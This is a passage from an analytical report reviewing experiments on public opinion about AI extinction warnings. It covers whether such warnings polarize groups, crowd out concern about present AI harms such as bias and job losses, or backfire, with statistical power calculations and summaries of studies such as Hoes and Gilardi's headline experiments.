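Watching videos from both sides raised the wage people preferred by about the same amount in all three groups. This is close to a direct test of the 1979 prediction, and it shows no sign that opponents and supporters became more divided. Some of the increase may have come from people picking up dollar figures mentioned in the videos, which could affect all three groups alike. On the question of how strongly they favored a raise, all three groups became slightly less favorable, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

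One-sided videos affected supporters and opponents less equally. Two videos against a higher wage moved supporters a dollar more than opponents, which narrowed the gap between them. Biased assimilation would predict the opposite, because supporters would resist the videos. Supporters may have moved more partly because they started with higher figures and had more room to come down.

Opinions can also spread out when group averages move together. Among people who watched one video from each side, both with older presenters, preferred wages had a standard deviation of $4.28, compared with $2.77 in the placebo group. The increase was smaller for the three other combinations of opposing videos. Guess and Coppock point out that the spread could grow if everyone moved in the same direction but some moved much further than others.

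Alexander Coppock has since collected more evidence for this pattern. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), he concluded from 20 survey experiments that information usually has a small effect in its intended direction and that the effect is similar across groups. His later book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, adds replications and reanalyses of other researchers' experiments.

The nanotechnology result may differ because most of its participants had an opinion but knew almost nothing about the subject. The two paragraphs mentioned consumer products, pollution and surveillance, which could have shown people how the subject connected to values they already held. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) distinguishes between moving from a moderate view to an extreme one, which it found does happen but rarely, and moving from neutral to moderate, which it calls "articulating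 a position". Turning a quick reaction into a considered view is closer to articulating a position. If people divide mainly when they first learn what a subject involves, extinction arguments would be most likely to divide people who have never heard them. At Harvard, the people who knew least about AI risk changed their estimates most, but none of them lowered their estimates.

### Asking people whether they changed gives a different answer

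The students in 1979 reported how much they had changed. The researchers didn't compare their opinions before and after, and there was no control group. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure in 2014 with 118 people recruited online, and got the same pattern when they asked the same question:

| Reported change in support for the death penalty (−8 to 8) | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford students, 1979 | +1.5 | −1.7 |
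| Online participants, 2014 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Like Lord and colleagues, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization when people reported how their opinions had changed, but it disappeared when they compared measured opinions. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication using measured change has found the polarization that Lord and colleagues reported.

People asked whether a text changed their views may find it hard to remember what they thought half an hour ago. A supporter who has just read a reassuring study might say "I'm more in favor now" to express agreement with it, but still rate their support 6 out of 7, exactly as before. Noah Wilson's AI pilot used this kind of question, asking readers whether a text had made them more concerned. If worried readers had said "more" and skeptics "less", that wouldn't have shown that the text had polarized them.

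The 2014 experiment also randomly assigned some people to read two inconclusive studies. Compared with them, people who read one study from each side believed slightly more strongly that the death penalty deters crime. Guess and Coppock estimated the difference at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents, though it was statistically significant only for opponents.

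### The largest AI test was about jobs

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had not become a strongly polarizing political subject. In October and November 2024, they ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group read no statement, and three other groups each read a short statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, and the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and lower wages. The balanced one gave both possibilities, and none of the three mentioned extinction.

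The table shows changes in percentage points compared with the control group. Participants could offer to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, or none.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

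The balanced statement raised demand for intervention about 60% as much as the pessimistic one did. This suggests the optimistic points offset some of the warning's effect, but the statements also included different policy promises, which may explain part of the difference.

People's views tended to converge. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among people who started out pessimistic about AI and work, while the other two statements raised concern about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. Some of this is probably a ceiling effect, because someone who would have mentioned job losses anyway can't be persuaded to start mentioning them.

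Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences in the statements' effects between people on the political left, center and right. These groups may still disagree about AI, because groups that start far apart can respond to a message in the same way. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides.

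Battiston and colleagues also concluded that the statements reduced polarization overall, but that finding depends on how they measured polarization. Their index is four times the product of the share of people choosing the optimistic option and the share choosing the pessimistic option. It is 1 if half choose each option and 0 if either option gets no responses. Before reading anything, about 16% of participants with a classifiable opinion were optimistic about AI and work and 52% were pessimistic, so the index was about 0.33 (4 × 0.16 × 0.52).

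When the index is applied to petitions, it can fall because people with strong views decide not to sign. The balanced statement cut willingness to sign the optimistic petition by 3.4 points, but it isn't clear how many of the people who were no longer willing to sign had become less optimistic. The convergence between groups with different starting opinions is better evidence because that comparison includes people who signed nothing.

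By the researchers' measure, though, the statements increased polarization among people over 65, people outside work or education, people with negative feelings about technology, and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. In the over-65 group, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points, compared with 0.9 points in the whole sample. The researchers examined many subgroups, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. The over-65 result would still be worth testing with extinction arguments, especially since older people might respond differently to a threat to humanity than to a threat to jobs they may already have left.

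### Extinction experiments rarely report who moved

Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples in their headline experiments by ideology and gender, which makes the experiments well suited to testing for polarization. Their article reports only average effects, so it doesn't show whether extinction headlines moved liberals and conservatives by different amounts. The data are public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

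Johanna, who ran the Oxford experiment with frightening and hopeful articles, found that women and older people were significantly more likely to support a pause in AI development. That difference could have existed before the experiment. The articles affected women more than men only if the gap in support between readers and the control group was larger among women.

Johanna's results also show why it's hard to judge changes in spread from a few percentages. The frightening article led more people to give existential risk the highest rating, which tends to spread opinion out, and fewer to give it the lowest, which tends to pull opinion together. Without the whole distribution, we can't tell which change affected the spread more.

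Field could compare experts who see AI as a tool with those who see it as an agent, but each group would have only around 11 people per reading.

### Party labels might polarize people when arguments don't

The statements about jobs came from a politician with no named party. Outside an experiment, people usually know who is making an argument, and they may care more about the source than the content. In experiments on welfare policy, *Party over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) found that students largely followed the position they believed their party held, even when the policy would otherwise have appealed to the other side. Information about a party's position is called a *party cue*.

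Party cues, which tell people where a party stands, can move supporters of opposing parties in opposite directions. The evidence for parallel movement doesn't rule this out. Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from research on party cues because their experiments gave people information without telling them that either party endorsed it.

In a second nanotechnology experiment, Kahan's team attributed arguments to fictional experts who appeared to hold different values. Participants tended to adopt the position of the expert who seemed to share their values, whichever position that was. When both sides included experts with values like theirs, participants with different outlooks tended to converge. If this applies to AI, an extinction warning from a Democratic senator might divide Americans, while the same warning from politicians in both parties might not.

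Experiments that attach party labels to extinction arguments are hard to find. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, study a related question about regulation. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment in August 2026 that asks some people to reflect on their economic group and others on their cultural group before they divide $100 among four organizations working on social and economic problems. It could show whether group identity changes how people respond to AI, but it doesn't test the effect of a party's endorsement or an extinction argument.

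The question may matter more now because partisan views of AI have been changing. In November 2025, Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reported that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned but differed over regulation. By February 2026, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported a poll in which 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

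Control of the White House may explain part of the shift in trust, since people often trust a government more when their own party runs it. Party cues may also have helped widen the gap between liberals and conservatives in concern about AI ending humanity. An experiment could test the effect of these cues by giving everyone the same extinction argument and randomly attributing it to a Democrat, a Republican, both or neither.

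### Detecting polarization takes a much larger sample

A study that is large enough to show that an argument raises concern is usually too small to show that it affects one party more than another. Suppose p(doom) estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, known as 80% *power*, and they use the usual 5% significance test. If they divide people equally between reading an argument and reading nothing, the total number they need is:

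N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / (effect size)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an average effect of 5 points, N is about 780, or 390 per group. Suppose half the participants are Democrats and half are Republicans, and the researchers want to detect a 5-point difference between the argument's effects on the two parties. Each party's effect is estimated from only half the sample, so the estimate's variance is twice as large. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the researchers need four times as many people.

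| What researchers want to detect | People needed | If first and second answers correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 5 points | about 780 | about 280 |
| 5-point difference between parties | about 3,100 | about 1,100 |
| 2.5-point difference between parties | about 12,500 | about 4,500 |

The last column assumes that researchers also ask for p(doom) beforehand and adjust for it. The figures leave out independents. If independents make up 40% of the sample, a study would need about 5,200 people to get 3,100 Democrats and Republicans.

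When an argument raises p(doom) by 5 points on average, even a 5-point difference in its effect between parties is large. The increase could be, for example, 7.5 points among Democrats and 2.5 among Republicans. A 2.5-point difference, with increases of about 6.3 points in one party and 3.8 in the other, might still matter politically if people heard the argument many times.

Wang's registration shows the same problem. With 600 people in three groups, the experiment should have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations between two groups. To be detected with the same power, a difference in how two kinds of people respond would have to be twice as large, at 0.56 standard deviations.

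The two largest experiments discussed here also have limited power to detect whether the arguments push groups further apart. In Hoes and Gilardi's third study, an equal split of the 4,800 participants would put 1,200 in each group. If answers on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the study would have 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.27 points between the headlines' effects on liberals and conservatives. The average effect of extinction headlines was 0.25 points, so to produce a difference that large, they would have to affect one side more than three times as much as the other.

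In the jobs experiment, the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. If people on the left and right each made up a third of the sample, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effect between them of about 8.5 points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The finding of no significant political differences is therefore stronger evidence against a large split than against a modest one.

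### What a study that finds no polarization can rule out

A *confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative than saying that the difference was not significant. Suppose an experiment with 780 people, split evenly between two parties, finds that an argument raised p(doom) by exactly 5 points in both. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to +7 points, so the true effects could be 8.5 points in one party and 1.5 in the other. With 12,500 people, the interval would extend less than 2 points on either side of zero, and the researchers could reasonably say that the argument did not divide the parties by much.

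They still couldn't rule out that it divided people along other lines, such as age, religion or trust in scientists. Comparing the overall spread of opinion doesn't require choosing the right groups, but it is a much less sensitive test. Suppose two equal groups start 20 points apart in p(doom), and an argument widens the gap to 25. If nothing else changes, the overall standard deviation rises only from 25 points to about 26. Detecting that increase would take roughly 8,400 people, and probably more because p(doom) answers are unevenly distributed. A study with a few hundred people could find no change in spread even if the argument had pushed the two groups apart.

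The answer can also depend on whether researchers measure the gap in percentage points or odds. Suppose an extinction argument raises worried people's estimate of the risk from 40% to 50% and skeptics' from 1% to 2%. The gap grows from 39 percentage points to 48. But the ratio of the worried group's odds to the skeptics' falls from 66 to 49, so on that scale the groups have converged. Percentage points are probably better for predicting how people would answer an ordinary poll, while odds better reflect how strongly each group responded to the evidence. Researchers should choose one before collecting the data, because otherwise they could report either polarization or convergence from the same answers.

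## Do extinction warnings crowd out concern about present harms?

Even if an extinction argument raised concern equally in every group, it could do damage by making people care less about the harms AI causes now. Hoes and Gilardi call this the *distraction hypothesis*. In their three experiments, extinction headlines made people more concerned about existential risks without consistently making them less concerned about immediate harms, though one experiment suggested some drop in concern about immediate harms. Surveys of the public also can't show whether extinction warnings take news coverage, money or lawmakers' time away from present harms.

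### Critics make several different claims

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand, as the philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists dominated the debate.

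Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms already happening, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate AI labs of using dubious research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still held this view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

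These critics make claims about public concern, news coverage, money and lawmakers' time, and any of these could change without the others. Voters might stay just as worried about biased hiring software while newspapers stop covering it. A legislature might spend months on rogue AI without any voter changing their mind. Hanna and Bender write mostly about regulators, so an experiment on the public doesn't test their main claim.

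In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie explain how extinction warnings might divert attention from other problems. People and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from each other about what deserves it, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects. If AI extinction becomes one of them, it may displace another AI problem or, as Richards and colleagues also mention, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. A study limited to AI would not detect a drop in concern about those non-AI threats.

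### Worry about one threat may displace another or spread to it

Psychologists have a similar idea about individuals, called the *finite pool of worry*. Under this theory, people can only worry so much, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Researchers first used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that later studies found the 2008 recession displaced some concern about climate change.

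The opposite prediction, *affect generalization*, is that worry about one threat spreads to others. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control could come to distrust AI in general, including software that screens job applications. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out both predictions and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large natural test of whether a new threat crowds out concern about an existing one. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was under a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. People also became slightly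 more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Evensen and colleagues did find that attention to climate fell. The share of UK tweets containing "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it arrived. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5% of the total, so adding them to the usual mix would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. People must also have been tweeting less about climate relative to other subjects.

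Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, researchers could not randomly assign exposure to the pandemic, and Evensen and colleagues acknowledge that climate protests and the Australian wildfires may have sustained concern about climate change.

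If extinction warnings work the same way, they could make people talk less about present harms without making them worry less. Worry also seems more likely to spread between two AI risks than between a virus and the climate, since both AI risks come from the same technology and often the same companies.

Extinction warnings could also reduce concern about present harms even if people's attention and worry are not limited. A biased hiring tool may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. That person could be as sure as before that AI discriminates, but rate the harm as less serious. To detect this, researchers have to ask about likelihood and seriousness separately.

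### Extinction headlines raised existential concern, with mixed effects on the rest

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific for three experiments in 2024. Nobody could take part in more than one.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 1 | May 21 | June 13 |
| Participants | 3,000 in the US | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | 4,800 in the US |
| Ratings used to test distraction | Capability | Likelihood, impact | Capability, likelihood, impact |
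| Statements rated for each type of outcome | One, chosen at random | One, chosen at random | All |

In each study, people read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

The capability ratings are ambiguous because respondents rated whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone could think AI capable of wrecking an election without expecting it to. The separate ratings of likelihood and impact are clearer. For example, a person who expects AI to replace many workers but thinks those workers will easily find other jobs could rate job losses 9 for likelihood and 3 for impact.

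Hoes and Gilardi also used *factor analysis*, which identifies groups of answers that rise and fall together. Ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. This matters because the two could hardly have moved in opposite directions if both had merely reflected a general dislike of AI.

These are the effects of the extinction headlines that the article reports. The adjusted p-values correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

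| Outcome | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
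| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 6–7% of the full range of the five-point scales.

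Six of the seven results for immediate risks are increases, and the increase in Study 1 is clearly significant even after correction. Extinction warnings therefore seem to raise concern about immediate risks rather than reduce it. But the seven results aren't independent, since some come from the same people answering similar questions, and the clearest increase is on the ambiguous capability question. The control group read nothing, so reading any bad news about AI might have had the same effect.

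The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms 0.42 points less significant on the ten-point scale but 0.36 points more likely. We would expect this combination if extinction made other harms look small by comparison. In Study 3, however, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points.

### How large a fall could the experiments have missed?

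A nonsignificant result means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with an effect that matters. For example, an experiment on 20 people would almost never find a significant distraction effect even if one existed, so failing to find one would not prove that extinction warnings are harmless.

We can estimate confidence intervals from the published figures. For immediate harms' impact in Study 3, a p-value of 0.45 means that the effect was about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The standard error was therefore about 0.146 points (0.11 / 0.755), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.11. The others follow in the same way:

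| Effect on immediate harms, 1–10 scales | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 3 | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood, Study 2 | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| Likelihood, Study 3 | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
| Impact, Study 2 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower |
| Impact, Study 3 | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that an effect is negligible. They decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything that large. The distraction hypothesis predicts a fall, so only the lower limit matters here, and the usual 5% standard corresponds to the lower end of a 90% interval. If the smallest fall that would matter is 0.2 points, all three results in Study 3 pass, because their lower limits are about −0.07 for capability, −0.14 for likelihood and −0.13 for impact. Hoes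 and Gilardi did not set a threshold in the article, and with a stricter one of 0.1 points, the likelihood and impact results would fail.

Study 3 had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Study 2, and its interval excludes a fall of that size. It is therefore better evidence against distraction than a nonsignificant result alone would be.

The difference between Studies 2 and 3 still needs an explanation. If the headlines had the same true effect on impact ratings in both studies, results this far apart would occur only about 1% of the time. Chance is a bit more plausible than that figure implies, because this discrepancy stands out among many results. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen immediate harm, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Rating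 the whole list may remind people how many harms there are.

Averaging the two impact results, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which is less than 2% of the scale. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.35 to +0.06. The fall would be slightly larger if the p-value in Study 2 was well below 0.005. By this estimate, the data rule out a large effect on impact ratings but not a small one.

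Correcting for multiple tests makes effects harder to establish, and so makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect. The fall in Study 2 would have counted as evidence of distraction before correction, but its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Missing the threshold by so little is not a good reason to dismiss the fall.

The intervals are also wider than we would expect from the number of participants. If Study 3 had put 1,200 people in each group and all of them had rated impact, a standard error of 0.146 would imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. Ratings spread evenly across the ten-point scale would have a standard deviation of only 2.9. Perhaps each person answered only some of the questions, in which case the comparisons include far fewer people than the total of 4,800 suggests.

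Hoes's wording of the conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present ones.

### Separate ratings can hide a change in priorities

People can give every AI risk a high rating, because rating one higher doesn't require them to rate another lower. Governments and charities have budgets, so they do face that choice. In this invented example, a person reads an extinction argument and is then asked about both kinds of risk in three ways:

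| Invented example | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about present harms (1–10) | 8 | 8 |
| Concern about extinction (1–10) | 6 | 9 |
| Which should government tackle first? | Present harms | Extinction |
| How would you split $100 between them? | $70 for present harms | $40 for present harms |

Judging by the first row alone, the argument would seem not to have distracted this person at all. But in the other answers, the person no longer ranks present harms first and cuts the money allocated to them by almost half.

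Hoes and Gilardi did include other measures that could help test for distraction. Participants ranked risks by impact in the first study, and by both impact and likelihood in the second. The researchers also asked about the importance of other societal issues, support for AI policies, and a petition for responsible AI development. The article lists these measures but doesn't report their results, so its conclusion is based on the ratings. The replication data are public, and the rankings would be the most useful place to start. The petition may be less informative about distraction, since people worried about either bias or extinction could sign it.

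A newspaper that runs five stories about extinction has usually given up five stories about something else, so researchers should also compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read about immediate harms. If stories about bias raise concern about bias by half a point and stories about extinction leave it unchanged, replacing the first with the second leaves concern half a point lower than it would have been, even though extinction stories don't reduce it. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups. Their article graphs ratings for each, but its regression results cover only the extinction headlines. The same data could show whether reading about immediate harms makes people less concerned about extinction, as advocates of extinction warnings sometimes fear.

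According to the University of Zurich, Gilardi also concluded that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support a narrower claim, because people rated immediate harms higher on capability and likelihood but not on impact. The higher likelihood ratings are unsurprising, since many of those harms have already happened. People also can't easily use a ten-point scale to show that they think one disaster would be a thousand times worse than another, so these answers don't show how they would weigh a small chance of extinction against a near-certainty of biased decisions.

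The result is starker when a question forces experts to choose. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers wrote about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten. After years of extinction warnings, researchers evidently still have other worries. But the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the warnings reduced those worries, and researchers' priorities may differ from the public's.

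Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the headline experiments since April 2025. The closest later evidence comes from Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet, a much longer warning than the headlines. It made readers more negative about AI but probably had little or no effect on whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The packet therefore seems neither to have distracted readers from that one present-day worry nor to have increased it much.

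### Attention, money and lawmakers' time need a different kind of evidence

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weigh against a simple version of the crowding-out hypothesis for individuals, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear extinction warnings, so the evidence on these institutional questions comes from observing what happened after 2023, which doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings.

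Swoboda and colleagues break the institutional claim into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. They find most of the claims unsupported. Risto Uuk, a coauthor, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

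Their case is strongest on investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as extinction warnings spread, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both. They also point out that academics and civil society figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives, and that business leaders have long dominated policy debates about their own industries. Tobacco and energy companies, however, usually did so by playing down risks.

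The evidence on lawmakers is more mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Present harms stayed on the agenda, but the vetoed bill still took up hearings, staff time and votes, so concern about extinction may still have taken lawmakers' time away from other issues.

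The UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the distraction hypothesis better. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally focus on global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming more than local air pollution. That is a reasonable explanation for one summit, but governments that accept it still need to address the other harms elsewhere.

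Swoboda and colleagues also cite Google search data, which suggest that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. In the underlying analysis, when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against AI bias, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by the same amount. Across 14 topics and people associated with present harms, searches clearly rose for two, clearly fell for two, and showed no clear change for the other ten. The analysis adjusted for general interest in AI, but a single news event could still have affected several of these searches at once.

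The best-known groups kept their funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, which is almost four times as much per year. Its support for Hanna's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so these figures mostly rule out a sudden collapse, not a slower loss or a smaller share of a fast-growing total.

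At least one prominent critic of AI hype no longer thinks that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's paper by saying that he had been wrong about this. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, about policy as well as public opinion. He said that AI safety and AI ethics groups had benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they were unwilling to work together. Safety advocates also have a practical reason to talk about present harms, because Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing people.

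### When is a shift in attention a distraction?

Even if a better study found that extinction warnings draw some attention away from present harms, it would not settle whether that shift is good or bad, because that depends on how large each risk is. Critics who call the shift a distraction assume that the attention belonged on present harms. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would see it as a correction.

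Price argues that *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and treats this as a crude upper limit on the risk of human extinction that anyone should accept from AI. By that standard, critics would need to be extraordinarily confident to dismiss the danger. The rule is less helpful for dividing a budget, since it can be used to judge whether a risk deserves attention but not how much. Price recommends working on present harms and extinction risk together.

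So how much the two concerns compete depends on the measures people choose. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Independent testing before release might do this, since testers could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Swoboda and colleagues accept that other measures involve a trade-off. Removing biased material from a model's training data, for example, might make its decisions fairer but do little to stop it from escaping human control.

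## Do extinction messages backfire or fail to move people to act?

Even if extinction warnings don't distract people from present harms, they may be a poor way to get people to sign a petition or join a campaign. Two studies have compared messages about extinction with messages about other AI harms, and the extinction messages came last in both. But a message that works less well than others can still help. A message backfires only if it leaves people less concerned, or less willing to act, than if they had never seen it, and no published experiment seems to have shown that an extinction argument does this on average.

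### Backfire is rare in research on other subjects

The idea that arguments often backfire spread after 2010, when the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested a correction to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe the claim.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, testing corrections on 52 issues, including many that divide Americans by party. None of the corrections reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. In a 2020 review, Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues concluded that backfire is not a robust effect and that unreliable survey questions may explain some apparent cases. Nyhan argued in 2021 that backfire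 is rare, and that false beliefs survive mostly because the effects of corrections fade and politicians keep repeating the claims.

These results make backfire unlikely for any new message, but they don't rule it out for extinction arguments. Wood and Porter corrected factual claims, whereas an extinction argument contains a prediction that nobody can check yet. They also measured people's beliefs, not their actions. Someone might accept a frightening warning and then avoid the subject because it is unpleasant.

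There is some evidence that frightening messages can backfire or fail to move people to act. *When Fear Backfires*, a study of social media, found that frightened people were less likely to pass on threatening messages than their stated intentions suggested. This is a looser sense of "backfire" than the one used in this report, since people can share a message less and still be more worried than before. A commentary published by Resilience argues that frightening messages work well only when they also make people feel able to do something about the danger. It mentions a project to reduce hostility between political groups in which several messages "either didn't work or backfired". A message that doesn't work wastes campaigners' effort, while one that backfires leaves them worse off than if they had sent nothing.

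### Readers doubted the frightening article, but it still raised concern most

In the Oxford experiment, the frightening article raised perceived existential risk more than the hopeful or mixed one, even though readers found it less credible. Johanna's analysis suggests that the article raised readers' estimate of the risk by frightening them, and that its lower credibility offset only part of this increase. An equally frightening article that readers found more credible might therefore have raised concern further.

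The explanation is less certain than the increase in perceived risk, because people who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to find the article both frightening and credible. Low credibility could also do harm that a single survey would not detect, such as making people pay less attention to the same campaigners next time.

A message can also be weaker than another without backfiring. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* measured the concern of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia before and after they read a story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, but significantly more when the story described an identifiable victim than when it gave statistics. This may put extinction arguments at a disadvantage, since a story in which everyone dies has no obvious individual to focus on.

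Higher concern doesn't guarantee action. In the jobs experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the balanced statement increased demand for government intervention but made people less willing to sign any petition. An extinction argument could conceivably have the same effect. Hoes and Gilardi's unreported petition results could help test this.

### Extinction came last in a British trial of eleven arguments

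In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, tested eleven arguments about AI's harms in a preregistered randomized trial of 3,467 British adults. On the lab's index of willingness to act, the environmental argument scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

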